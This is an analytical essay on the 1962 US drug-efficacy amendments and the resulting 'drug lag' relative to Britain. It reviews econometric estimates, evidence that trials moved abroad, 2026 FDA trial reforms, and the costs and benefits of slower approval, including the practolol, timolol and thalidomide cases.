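After 1962, American drug companies worked under a strict new safety law while similar companies in Britain had lighter rules. This gave economists an unusual chance to measure how such a law affects innovation. They still disagreed about how much the law had reduced the number of new medicines, because several other things changed at about the same time.

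### What the 1962 amendments changed

From 1938, American companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. The FDA had 60 days to reject the drug. If it did nothing, the company could start selling.

In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Before testing a drug on people, a company had to submit its animal results and a trial plan to the FDA, which could stop the trial. A drug no longer gained approval automatically after 60 days, so the company had to wait for the FDA's decision, however long it took. Companies could advertise only claims that the FDA had approved.

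Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, almost all of them outside the United States. In *Regulation and Drug Development*, Wardell and Lasagna (1975) pointed out that the FDA had never approved thalidomide for sale, and argued that the new requirements wouldn't have prevented a similar disaster. Both were clinical pharmacologists and critics of the law, and their publisher, the American Enterprise Institute, is a think tank that favours free markets.

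The FDA's average approval time rose from seven months before the amendments to 27 months by 1967, and the number of new medicines fell sharply over the same years. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) measured the fall in new chemical entities, compounds that nobody has marketed before, which excludes new brands, doses and combinations of old drugs.

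| Period | New chemical entities | Companies introducing at least one | New entities' share of prescription drug sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–61 | 233 | 51 | 20.0% |
| 1962–66 | 93 | 34 | 8.6% |
| 1967–71 | 76 | 23 | 5.5% |

Slower approval alone can't explain these figures. If the FDA simply took 20 months longer to approve each drug, the number of approvals would dip for a while and then recover as the delayed drugs came through. Wardell and Lasagna saw no sign of this recovery by 1975. Companies must have been bringing fewer drugs to the point of approval, or giving up on more of them along the way.

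### Wardell's comparison with Britain

*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the new drugs that reached each country between 1962 and 1971. An updated version in the 1975 book covers 180 drugs in nine areas of medicine, which is a large sample but not every new medicine. Wardell had to combine several incomplete sources, including one that covered sales through retail pharmacies but not hospitals.

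Earlier accounts had mostly listed drugs that Americans received late, without counting those that Americans received first. Many also left out drugs that had reached only one of the two countries. Wardell counted all three groups and added up each country's leads in "drug-years". A drug available two years earlier in Britain gives Britain two drug-years.

| | Britain ahead | United States ahead |
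|---|---|---|
| Drugs on sale in both countries by the end of 1971, but earlier in one | 43 | 25 |
| Average lead | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Total lead | 120 drug-years | 59 drug-years |
| Drugs on sale in only one country at the end of 1971 | 77 | 21 |
| Average time on sale there | 3.3 years | 3.2 years |
| Total time on sale there | 256 drug-years | 68 drug-years |

Another 14 drugs reached both countries in the same year. Across the 82 drugs that both countries eventually had, Britain's net lead averaged only about nine months. Most of the difference came from the 77 drugs that Americans couldn't yet buy.

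Some of those 77 were just late. Cromolyn sodium, an asthma treatment, went on sale in Britain in 1968 and in the United States in 1973, after 55 other countries already had it. In a comparison that stops in 1971, it looks like a drug that America never received. Any study of recent launches has this problem, because its data don't show whether a missing product will arrive later or never.

The gap was clearest for heart, lung and digestive drugs and for diuretics, while the two countries were about even on cancer drugs. Grabowski and colleagues suggested that companies could prove an antibiotic worked more easily than they could a heart drug, which would explain a longer delay for heart drugs if the proof-of-efficacy rule caused the lag. The pattern isn't perfect, since Wardell's original paper listed antibacterial drugs among those with the most marked lag.

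The main weakness of the comparison is that it begins in 1962, the same year as the amendments, so it can show that Britain was ahead but not that the amendments were the reason. Some of the gap may be older, because the United States had reviewed drugs for safety since 1938 and Britain began only in 1963. Grabowski (1976), in *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, noted that fewer new drugs were reaching Americans than Europeans throughout the period covered by the FDA's own figures, which began in 1960.

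Later comparisons found a smaller gap, but Britain stayed ahead. Lasagna, Wardell and colleagues (1978), in *Pharmaceutical Innovation*, counted 82 drugs that were new to either country in 1972–76. Among those that reached both, 2.4 times as many arrived first in Britain as in the United States. Britain also had 2.6 times as many of the drugs that reached only one country, down from nearly four times in the earlier study. They thought that American regulators had become more realistic and British ones more cautious, but they couldn't say how much each change had contributed. *The drug lag*, a further update, shows that between 1977 and 1987 Britain was first with 114 drugs and the United States with 41.

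### Five explanations for the fall

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, economists at Duke University, listed five explanations for the fall in the number of new American drugs. More than one could be true.

Regulation received the most attention as an explanation. Extra tests and longer waits made each drug more expensive, so companies could afford to develop fewer of them, even if the FDA rejected very little. Lasagna and colleagues surveyed the industry and found that, of the drugs for which companies had filed plans for human trials before 1970, only 12.5% had reached an application for approval. The FDA approved 88% of the applications within five years. Companies had abandoned nearly all the drugs that failed, so the law must have worked mainly through cost and delay. Counting the products that a regulator blocks would miss most of this effect.

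The FDA's first response was that the country had lost only drugs of little value, and that important new ones were still arriving at a steady rate. Grabowski collected four lists of important drugs that FDA officials had drawn up in different years. Adding up the entries for a period before the amendments and one after them gives very different results:

| Year of the FDA's list | Important drugs from 1957–61 | Important drugs from 1966–70 | Change |
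|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 76 | 41 | −46% |
| 1972 | 32 | 23 | −28% |
| 1973 | 37 | 26 | −30% |
| 1974 | 22 | 20 | −9% |

Only the last list supports the claim of a steady rate. But on all four, the number of important drugs fell by much less than two-thirds, the drop in new drugs overall, so minor drugs probably did account for more than their share of the loss.

Other evidence goes against the FDA. The economist Sam Peltzman looked at ratings by hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association, and found that both before and after 1962, fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective. The average new drug also won about 0.1% of prescriptions in both periods. If the law had mostly removed drugs that doctors didn't want, that average should have risen. Market share is an imperfect measure of medical value, since it also depends on advertising and on how common a disease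 is, but Grabowski and colleagues saw no reason to think these influences had changed enough to hide an improvement.

The FDA later accepted that the fall in new drugs was real and blamed a shortage of research opportunities. It argued that the discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s had solved the easier problems, and that further progress had to wait for advances in basic science. FDA Commissioner Alexander Schmidt pointed out that new drugs had also become rarer in Britain, France and West Germany. Sceptics replied that the American government was spending heavily on basic medical research, which should have created new opportunities.

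The thalidomide disaster could also have reduced innovation by making people more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that it had made doctors slower to prescribe new drugs and companies slower to risk their reputations on them. He told a Senate committee that new drugs would have become rarer even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years". The effect of this caution is especially hard to separate from the effect of regulation because the disaster led to both the caution and the law.

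The last explanation was that safety science had become more expensive. Researchers had better ways to test for poisoning and birth defects. An executive at the drug company Eli Lilly argued that companies would have adopted many of these tests without a law, to protect themselves from lawsuits and lost goodwill. If so, some of the spending the law required would have happened anyway.

### Forecasts and regressions from American data

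In 1973, Peltzman estimated the law's effect by forecasting how many new drugs would have appeared without it. In his model, companies introduce more drugs when demand grows, with demand measured by such things as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962, used it to predict the number of new drugs in later years, and subtracted the number that actually appeared.

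Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments and used it to estimate what the law had cost consumers. But the model didn't include the supply of scientific ideas, the cost of testing or the caution that followed thalidomide. If any of these reduced innovation after 1962, the forecast would have been too high even without the amendments, and Peltzman would have attributed that part of the shortfall to the law.

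A year earlier, the economist Martin Baily had tried to separate regulation from the shortage of research opportunities. Baily measured research productivity, which is the number of new drugs that American companies discovered and introduced per dollar of research spending about five years earlier. With data for 1954–69, Baily estimated this equation:

**log(N/E) = 4.708 − 1.337D − 0.03854P**

N is the number of new drugs and E is research spending. D is 0 before the amendments and 1 from 1962 onwards. P is the average number of new drugs introduced each year between seven and thirteen years earlier. Baily used it as a proxy for exhausted opportunities, reasoning that a period with many discoveries leaves fewer to make later.

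Because the equation uses natural logarithms, the coefficient on D implies that the law multiplied the research spending needed for each new drug by e^1.337, or about 3.8, if the stock of opportunities stayed the same. The equation fitted the data very well, and both regulation and exhausted opportunities appeared to matter.

When Grabowski and colleagues then added five more years of data, the coefficient on P, the measure of exhausted opportunities, shrank from 0.03854 to 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. The coefficient on D rose to 2.26, which would mean that the law had made each new drug nearly ten times as expensive. The law had not changed enough to justify such a jump. Research productivity had kept falling, and because P no longer explained any of the fall, more of it showed up in the coefficient on D, the only other variable in the equation.

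This problem came partly from Baily's measure, which counted past discoveries but could not count new scientific knowledge. It also came from studying a single country. Any lasting change that began around 1962 would look like an effect of the amendments unless a researcher thought of it and found a good way to measure it.

### Britain as a control

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas avoided this by using Britain, which didn't have the new rule, as a control to show roughly what would have happened in America without it. They only had to assume that a worldwide shortage of ideas would affect British laboratories about as much as American ones, so they didn't need to measure scientific opportunities. The same reasoning applied to better safety tests, which British companies could also use, and to caution after thalidomide, which should if anything have been greater in Britain because the drug had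 harmed children there.

British rules remained much lighter during the 1960s. In 1963, a new committee began reviewing the safety of drugs before they were sold. Companies took part voluntarily, but nearly all complied. Britain didn't require companies to provide formal proof that drugs worked, or to submit plans before human trials, until its Medicines Act took effect in 1971.

The three economists calculated the number of new drugs that each country's laboratories discovered and introduced at home per million dollars of research, adjusted for inflation:

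| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, drug research productivity fell by a factor of 5.9 in America and 2.8 in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen only as much as Britain's without the amendments, then the amendments account for the remaining factor of about 2.1 (5.9 divided by 2.8), which means they roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug.

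The timing supports this result. British productivity declined fairly steadily, by about 15% a year, while most of the American fall came soon after 1962. In the early 1970s, after Britain tightened its own law, British productivity fell by more than half and American productivity by only a quarter. One would expect this if proof-of-efficacy rules are expensive, although a few years of data can't rule out other causes.

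Grabowski and colleagues also put the British trend into an equation like Baily's:

**log(N/E) = −0.49 − 0.85D − 0.10T₁ − 0.15T₂**

T₁ counts the years up to 1960 and T₂ counts the years after it. The economists fixed the last coefficient at 0.15, the British rate of decline, rather than estimating it from American data. They then estimated how much of the remaining American fall could be attributed to D. The coefficient of 0.85 means the amendments multiplied the cost of a new drug by about 2.3.

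They checked the result by replacing D with the FDA's average approval time, which rose gradually instead of all at once. They also let the gap between research spending and a drug's introduction grow from two and a half years to eight. These checks gave estimates that the amendments had multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, and in each case the amendments accounted for more than a third of the total increase in cost. They concluded that the amendments had probably at least doubled the cost, although their lowest estimate was slightly less than double.

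They called their approach conservative because they had chosen assumptions that should make the law's effect look smaller:

- They treated the entire British decline as if regulation had played no part in it, even though Britain began safety reviews in 1963. In one test, their best estimate was a drop of about 30% in British productivity that year, but eleven annual figures were too few to show whether it was real.
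- British companies also wanted to sell in America, so the American law raised some of their costs too. The comparison counts those costs as part of the natural trend.
- If they had let the American data determine the trend after 1960, it would have been about 9% a year instead of 15%, leaving more of the fall for the law to explain.
- They measured only the cost of each drug. If lower profits also led companies to do less research, the total loss of new drugs was larger.

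The estimate is conservative only with respect to these errors. Using Britain as a control removes causes that both countries share, but not an American cause that began at the same time as the amendments. For example, if American doctors became more afraid of malpractice suits than British doctors did, the effect would be wrongly attributed to the FDA. The British data also included only two years before the amendments, so an unusually good 1960 or 1961 would distort every later comparison. American research moving to Britain could also bias the control.

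Even so, this was a much better test than Peltzman's or Baily's. It found that the law had a large effect, but also that productivity fell to about a third of its earlier level in Britain, which lacked most of the law's requirements. That is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's conclusion that the amendments caused the whole American fall.

### The echo effect

When Commissioner Schmidt pointed to falling numbers of new drugs in Europe, he wrongly treated the European figures as independent of American law. American companies accounted for between 38% and 47% of prescription drug sales in Britain from 1962 to 1974, so a rule that reduced their output would also reduce the number of new drugs that reached British patients. This is an echo effect, in which a rule in one country lowers output in another because the second depends on the first.

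Suppose that Britain receives 100 new drugs a year, 45 of them from American laboratories. If an American law halves the output of those laboratories, Britain will receive about 78, although no British law or company has changed. A researcher who took this 22% fall as proof of a worldwide shortage of ideas would underestimate the American law's effect.

The number of American discoveries reaching Britain fell from 57 in 1960–62 to 21 in 1969–71. Grabowski and colleagues found that this was a major reason for the overall decline in British drug introductions. American regulation could explain the fall, but so could American laboratories running out of ideas. The figures therefore weaken Schmidt's argument but don't disprove it.

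The effect of American delays on British launches should have been strongest at first. Before 1962, American companies usually launched a drug at home and exported it later, so a delay in America also delayed the drug in Britain. Companies could weaken this link by launching abroad first, but that took time to arrange.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas solved most of the problem by counting only British discoveries when they measured British productivity. But American regulation still affected British productivity because British companies also relied on American sales. The higher cost of entering the American market made some drugs less worthwhile to develop anywhere, and the economists couldn't remove that effect by changing which drugs they counted.

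Europe similarly depends on American developers for most of its leading AI models, so an American safety rule that delayed a model everywhere would create no gap between American and European release dates.

### Launches, factories and trials that moved abroad

The drug-lag studies also offer some of the clearest evidence that companies will move part of their work when a rule tightens. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon (1977) took every drug discovered by an American laboratory and introduced in Britain, and checked whether Americans could buy it yet.

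| Introduced in Britain | Total | In America first | Same year | In Britain first | Not yet in America | Britain first or only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | 57 | 38 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 11% |
| 1963–65 | 33 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 36% |
| 1966–68 | 24 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 42% |
| 1969–71 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| 1972–74 | 28 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 64% |

The percentages exaggerate the change somewhat. The number of drugs that reached Britain first or exclusively tripled, from six to 18, but their share rose about sixfold because far fewer drugs were reaching America first. Some of the 12 drugs missing from America in the last period had also been on sale in Britain for only a year or two.

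Launching a drug first in Britain creates a lag in the United States without necessarily moving any research. But another American law barred companies from exporting a drug that the FDA hadn't approved, except to an expert who would use it for research. A company that wanted to sell in Britain while it waited for FDA approval therefore had to manufacture the drug outside the United States, which gave it a reason to build factories abroad.

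American drug companies began building factories abroad before 1962, partly because of tariffs and taxes, so not all of this investment was a response to the amendments. But according to Grabowski, no other American industry with large foreign operations launched its new products abroad first, and it seems unlikely that drug companies would have chosen to launch first in Britain's much smaller market without a regulatory reason.

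Companies also moved human trials abroad, even though the FDA had generally refused to accept foreign trials as evidence. A company that tested a drug abroad had to repeat the trials in America before it could sell the drug there. But fewer than one in ten drugs that entered human trials reached the market, so a company could test ten drugs abroad, drop the nine that failed, and repeat the trials in America only for the one that succeeded.

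Lasagna and Wardell surveyed the 15 largest American companies, which did 80% of the industry's research. Before 1966 almost none of these companies' new drugs were first tested on people abroad, but by 1974 about half were. The larger study by Lasagna and colleagues covered 36 American-owned companies and found a lower share, 34% in 1973, but it was still rising in 1975. Some research directors had expected the shift abroad to slow as foreign costs and rules increased.

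Relocation took several years to appear in the trial figures, but launches shifted much sooner. The share of launches that reached Britain first or exclusively had more than tripled by 1963–65. A researcher who looked only at trial locations in 1966 could have concluded that companies were not relocating.

Most research spending stayed in the United States. The foreign share of American companies' research spending rose from 5% in 1961 to 15.4% in 1974, with most of the increase after 1971. Their domestic spending more than doubled over the same period, after inflation. First trials on people are usually small, so companies could move many of them abroad without moving much of their budget. Spending also grew faster in other countries for reasons unrelated to American law, including faster growth in foreign drug sales.

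Large companies could move abroad more easily because they already had foreign factories and staff, while a small company usually had to find a foreign partner and license its drug. The four largest companies' share of American innovation, measured by the early sales of new drugs, rose from 24% in 1957–61 to 48.7% in 1967–71, although their share of all drug sales hardly changed. In Britain, the four largest companies' share of innovation fell during the 1960s, which suggests that the American change wasn't just part of a worldwide trend towards bigger research projects.

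Britain required less proof before a drug went on sale, but it also relied more on outside medical experts and on monitoring drugs after launch. The movement is therefore clear evidence of relocation to a country with lighter rules before sale, but establishing leakage would also require evidence that British patients or trial volunteers were less protected overall.

### Early trials in China and Australia

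American officials now have a similar worry about Phase 1 trials, the small early studies that mainly test whether a drug is safe in people. China overtook the United States in the number of these trials in 2024, according to B2B News' *US loses drug lead to China, FDA warns* (2026). Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Makes Case for Overhauling Early Clinical Development to Reclaim US Leadership* (2026) reports that, according to the FDA, a Phase 1 trial can take up to two years in America and about nine months in China. Companies also run early trials in Australia because they can start them quickly there.

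A larger Chinese share of drug development doesn't prove that trials have moved. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas* (2026) describes a study in the medical journal *JAMA* that counted 10,417 drug-development programmes worldwide in 2015 and 18,999 in 2024. China now shares the lead in early development with the United States. Because the total grew by 82%, China could have caught up through its own companies' new drugs, without any American company moving a trial. The 1970s surveys were more informative because they followed American-owned drugs and recorded where each was first tested.

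It is also unclear how much of the lag is due to American regulation. The rule that a company must submit a plan before human trials dates from the 1962 amendments, but a trial can now go ahead 30 days after the FDA receives the application. *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan from HHS, the department that oversees the FDA, describes this wait as comparable to those in China and Australia. Much of the delay comes earlier. Companies that ask to meet the FDA before applying submit their application an average of 380 days after that request, and presumably spend part of that time on their own preparation.

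Hospitals also cause delays. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, blamed delays on slow contract negotiations with hospitals, repeated ethics reviews and the FDA's own process, according to PharmTech's *Reasons to Pay Attention to Makary's Comments Around Losing Drug Development Ground* (2026). China had modernised its approval process so that some trials could begin without an explicit decision from the regulator. Loosening a safety rule won't bring back a trial that an American company moved because a hospital took months to sign a contract.

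The government announced reforms in June 2026. RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* (2026) explains that under the main FDA pilot, drug companies will prepare their applications with research institutions such as academic medical centres, and can submit them in parts. The FDA has also asked Congress for an optional route into early trials that would rely more on existing evidence and alternative tests. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that the agency considers this route especially important for small companies, which face proportionally greater barriers, as they did in the 1970s.

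The FDA still influences trials abroad because companies need its approval to sell in America. In 2026 senior officials warned companies that applications based on foreign trials would face closer checks on whether the data were reliable and ethically obtained. This is a more flexible version of the old refusal to accept foreign data. A company can save time by testing a drug in China, but it may lose that time later if the FDA doesn't trust the results.

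The FDA formally launched the pilot on 15 September, according to *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026). *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (BioCentury, 2026) reports that the agency planned to choose outside reviewers by the end of the year and receive the first applications in 2027. There are no results yet, but if companies in the pilot bring early trials back to America while similar companies outside it don't, that would be good evidence that the application process had driven some of the trials away.

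## What the drug lag cost and what it prevented

A slower flow of new drugs harms patients only if the missing drugs would have done more good than harm. Economists and doctors have tried to estimate both the harms and the benefits of delay since the early 1970s. Most found that delay did more harm than it prevented, but their estimates depend heavily on how they counted.

### The two errors

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying or rejecting a good one. More testing makes the first error less likely but keeps good drugs from patients for longer.

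Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to require one more year of tests. Let p be the chance that the drug is good, and B the number of lives it would then save in that year. If the drug is bad, it will kill H people before anyone notices, and q is the chance that the extra tests would reveal the danger. Waiting saves lives on average if

**(1 − p)qH > pB**

If a drug has a 95% chance of being good and would save 1,000 lives a year, waiting a year to test it loses 950 lives on average. If a bad drug would kill 10,000 people and the tests have an even chance of revealing this, waiting saves only 250 lives on average (0.05 × 0.5 × 10,000). If it would kill 100,000, waiting saves 2,500, so it is the better choice. Much of the argument over the 1962 amendments has been about how likely the tests are to reveal harm, because tests that can't find it only add delay.

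Victims of delay are harder to identify than victims of unsafe drugs. A patient injured by a drug has a doctor who saw the injury and perhaps a lawyer, while a patient who dies waiting for a heart drug looks like any other heart patient. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argued in *Deadly Overcaution* that whenever the FDA announces a drug that will save lives, people have already died waiting for it. Seidman (1977) reported in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that, according to FDA Commissioner Schmidt, the agency could find no congressional hearing on its failure to approve a drug, while hearings attacking its approvals were too frequent to count. Officials who wanted to avoid criticism therefore had good reason to refuse approval.

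A regulator also has a harder time learning from the second error. If it approves a bad drug, injuries eventually show up, but if it blocks a good one, nobody takes the drug, so no evidence appears. Wardell (1979), in *Rx*, described an FDA reviewer who in 1969 stopped the drug company Squibb from testing whether aspirin prevented second heart attacks. Five years later the government started its own $16 million study of the same question.

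Some of a strict regulator's successes are invisible too. A company that expects a refusal may never apply, and nobody counts the people its drug would have injured.

### Peltzman's calculation

Peltzman's 1973 study estimated in dollars what consumers gained and lost from the amendments. He used consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would pay for something and what they actually pay. Suppose doctors would prescribe a drug a million times a year at a price of $5, and that number would fall in a straight line to zero as the price rose to $15. The average surplus at the $5 price is $5 per prescription, so consumers lose $5 million a year if the drug never arrives.

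The law was also supposed to save consumers money by removing drugs that didn't work. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been misleading doctors, demand for a new drug would start high and fall as doctors learned the truth. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that consumers had wasted little money on useless drugs before 1962. He also counted the lower demand for new drugs after the amendments as a loss, because the law limited what companies could tell doctors.

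Seidman summarised the results, in dollars of the time:

| Effect of the amendments on consumers | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | about $100 million gained |
| Fewer new drugs, and less information about them | $300–400 million lost |
| Less competition, so higher prices for existing drugs | about $50 million lost |
| Net effect | $250–350 million lost |

Peltzman compared the net loss to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases, according to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021). He also estimated, more roughly, that delays to especially effective drugs cost about another $200 million a year and that avoiding drug injuries saved less than $50 million, according to *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985).

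Peltzman blamed the law for the whole fall in new drugs, which was probably his best-known mistake. But even if the law caused only a third of the losses in the table, that third would come to between $117 million and $150 million a year, more than the $100 million in savings.

The assumption that doctors can recognise a useless drug within four years matters more. If they can't, demand for the drug stays high and Peltzman's method counts it as valuable. He relied on this assumption both to conclude that removing bad drugs saved little and to count the lower demand after 1962 as a loss. If exaggerated advertising had inflated demand before 1962, the later fall would be a sign that the law was working.

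There are good reasons to doubt that doctors learn so quickly. Seidman pointed out that they can't run controlled experiments on their own patients or read the whole medical literature, so they rely on what manufacturers tell them. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Peltzman argued that if a drug had real merit, "somebody ought to be buying it". Even if that is true, people might still buy drugs without merit. Senator Gaylord Nelson replied that doctors often prescribed one drug that most experts thought they should hardly use at all. Gieringer, who agreed with Peltzman that the law did more harm than good, noted that worthless patent medicines had often been extremely profitable.

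Nelson also demanded that Peltzman name one important drug that the British had and Americans didn't. Peltzman declined, saying that he was no pharmacologist and that his estimate also covered drugs nobody had developed. Nelson told him he had "no case at all". The FDA assured the same hearing that Americans weren't missing any important drug known to be safe and effective. As Seidman noted, this was nearly true by definition, because the FDA considered a drug safe and effective only if the evidence met its own standards. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau retracted the agency's earlier statements about the lag.

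### Practolol and the lives lost to delay

Wardell's most striking example was practolol, a beta-blocker. Beta-blockers reduce the heart's workload and can prevent deaths among people who have had a heart attack. In 1979 he estimated that practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if it were available and doctors used it "optimally" in these patients.

By then Britain had already taken practolol tablets off the market. Regulators there had cleared the drug in 1970 after animal tests and clinical trials, and more than 250,000 people had taken it for at least a year, according to a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1976). In June 1974 a letter in the *British Medical Journal* linked it to eye inflammation and rashes. By the end of the year doctors had also linked it to an unusual form of peritonitis that could block the intestine. ICI, the manufacturer, restricted it to hospitals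 in 1975, and the tablets left the market in 1976 (Hansard, 1978).

In a written answer in Hansard (1976), a minister reported 14 deaths among patients who had received practolol. Surgeons had found gut damage in 12 of them, while the other two had severe skin reactions but were also taking other drugs. The regulator had reports of nearly 500 eye reactions. Wright (1975), in *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration*, described 27 patients with eye damage, three of whom had lost most of their sight. The real totals were probably higher, since Sydney Tierney, a member of Parliament, found six more cases in his constituency after a single newspaper article.

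Wardell knew all this when he made his estimate, and considered the side effects minor compared with the benefit to heart patients. He may have been right on the numbers alone, but his figure of 10,000 lives needs several corrections. Even in 2000, doctors prescribed beta-blockers to only a minority of heart attack patients (Howard and Ellerbeck, 2000, *Optimizing Beta-Blocker Use After Myocardial Infarction*). At that level of use, practolol would have saved fewer than 5,000 lives a year. Americans also already had another beta-blocker, propranolol, so practolol should be compared with that drug. And according to Gieringer, nobody ever asked the FDA to approve practolol, so the agency can't have delayed an application, though the law may have discouraged one.

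A longer review in Britain might not have caught the problem either. Animal tests had missed it, and so did a further long-term animal study under way when the reports came in. In the formula above, q was close to zero. The British health minister who answered Tierney said that only trials with many thousands of patients could have detected such a reaction beforehand, and that such trials would have kept a valuable drug from other patients. Faster warnings were a more realistic remedy. Abraham and Davis (2006), in *Testing times*, argue that British regulators knowingly let drugs of uncertain safety onto the market, but were slow to warn doctors and wanted certainty before withdrawing any drug.

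Timolol, another beta-blocker, is a better example of a harmful delay. The FDA approved it for preventing second heart attacks in November 1981, seven months after a study showed that it could save between 6,500 and 10,000 American lives a year. Gieringer calculated that about 4,000 to 5,800 people died unnecessarily in those months. The figure rises to between 45,000 and 70,000 if the delay is counted from 1974, when the first evidence for beta-blockers appeared. The higher range is much less convincing, since it holds only if regulators would have acted on early evidence and doctors would have prescribed the drug to everyone who needed it. American doctors could already prescribe propranolol for the same purpose, although the FDA hadn't approved that use and many doctors were reluctant.

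Gieringer also estimated the deaths caused by delaying all new drugs. He used mortality statistics and the opinions of medical experts to estimate how much of the decline in American death rates between 1950 and 1977 was due to new medicines. On that basis, a one-year delay would cause between 37,000 and 76,000 deaths a decade. Reviews of important drugs were taking 8 to 19 months, which gave a range of 21,000 to 120,000. He compared this with the deaths and serious injuries that America had avoided by having stricter rules than other countries, which he put at about 5,000 a decade and at most 10,000.

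The gap is large enough that some error would not erase it, but several of Gieringer's choices widened it. He assumed that a year's delay in approval pushed back all of a drug's later benefits by a year. Yet he acknowledged that doctors had underused blood pressure drugs for more than a decade after approval, until a public education campaign changed their habits. Most of the life-saving drugs in his data also predated the 1962 law. He could count only disasters that had happened somewhere, so he left out any that strict rules prevented everywhere.

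The average delay is also a poor guide to how long the most important drugs waited. In *Do Important Drugs Reach the Market Sooner?*, Dranove and Meltzer (1994) tracked drugs approved in America between 1950 and 1986 from first patent application to approval, and found that the more important drugs got through faster. If the most valuable drugs waited less than average, multiplying the average delay by the value of all drugs exaggerates the loss.

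### Thalidomide and the drugs America avoided

The FDA's great success was keeping thalidomide off the market. Frances Kelsey, one of its medical officers, held up the application because she thought the company hadn't tested the drug properly. Gieringer estimated that approval would have caused 10,000 to 19,000 more casualties in the United States. Even without approval, the company gave 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 American doctors for "experimental" use. The doctors didn't have to tell patients the drug was experimental. About 20,000 patients took it, and ten of their babies were born with deformities.

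The critics Wardell and Lasagna thought the law passed in response to thalidomide wouldn't have made any difference, and Charles Hooper and David Henderson repeated the argument in an article quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*. The older law had already kept thalidomide off the market. Requiring proof of efficacy wouldn't have stopped the drug, because it worked as a sedative. More animal testing might not have stopped it either, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reproduce the birth defects.

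These are good arguments against the proof-of-efficacy rule, but not against the whole law. The law's controls on human trials and a new rule requiring patients' consent might well have prevented some of the ten American cases. Ending automatic approval also mattered, because under the 60-day limit the country's safety had depended on an official who kept objecting. Seidman thought it unwise for any system to rely on that much luck and courage.

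America was also lucky that other countries had used the drug first, because news of the injuries in Europe settled the question of approval before the FDA had to decide. Gieringer suggested that if every country had been as cautious as the FDA, the disaster might have happened in the United States instead.

Gieringer's review of other drug disasters suggests that stricter tests would have prevented some but not most:

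| Drug | What happened | Would stricter testing before sale have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Clioquinol | About 11,000 people in Japan suffered nerve damage | Probably, since doctors elsewhere already suspected it was toxic |
| Isoproterenol inhalers | About 3,500 deaths from asthma, many of them in Britain | Probably not, because the danger came from overuse outside the clinic |
| Practolol | About 1,000 claims of injury in Britain | Doubtful, because the harm appeared only after very wide use |
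| Chloramphenicol | Fatal reactions in one patient in 25,000 to 50,000 | No, because trials were far too small to reveal it |

Supporters of the FDA had broader figures. The consumer group Public Citizen counted 56 drugs launched in 1970 or later that France, Germany, Britain or the United States had withdrawn for safety reasons by the end of 1992. France had withdrawn 31, Germany 30, Britain 23 and the United States nine, according to the trade publication BioWorld.

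Part of this difference is automatic, because a country can't withdraw a drug it never approved. But in Wardell's sample from 1962–71, Britain had only about one and a half times as many drugs as the United States (159 of the 180, compared with 103), while it had two and a half times as many withdrawals. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests that the FDA was screening out more dangerous drugs rather than just approving fewer drugs overall.

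New drugs nevertheless accounted for a small part of the harm from medicines. Wardell and Lasagna cited a study of more than 6,000 hospital patients in which 27 died from their treatment. New or recent drugs were involved in only two of those deaths.

### Faster reviews after 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 offers a better test of the harm caused by delay than a comparison of the years before and after 1962, because it sped up reviews without repealing the 1962 requirements. Drug companies agreed to pay fees, and in return the FDA had to meet deadlines for its reviews.

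Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 180,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that the extra speed lost at most about 56,000. They reached this upper limit by attributing every safety withdrawal after the law began to the law, and by assuming that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. A related estimate by Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18–31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion. Even the lowest gain exceeds the highest cost, but only by $1.4 billion.

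The upper limit may be too low. Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999, left the market in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If each case shortened a life by just one year, Vioxx alone would exceed the limit. But the FDA might have approved Vioxx even after a slower review. The benefits are uncertain too, because Philipson and colleagues converted economic gains into years of life. Those gains reflect medical value only if buyers choose drugs well, an assumption that also weakened Peltzman's work.

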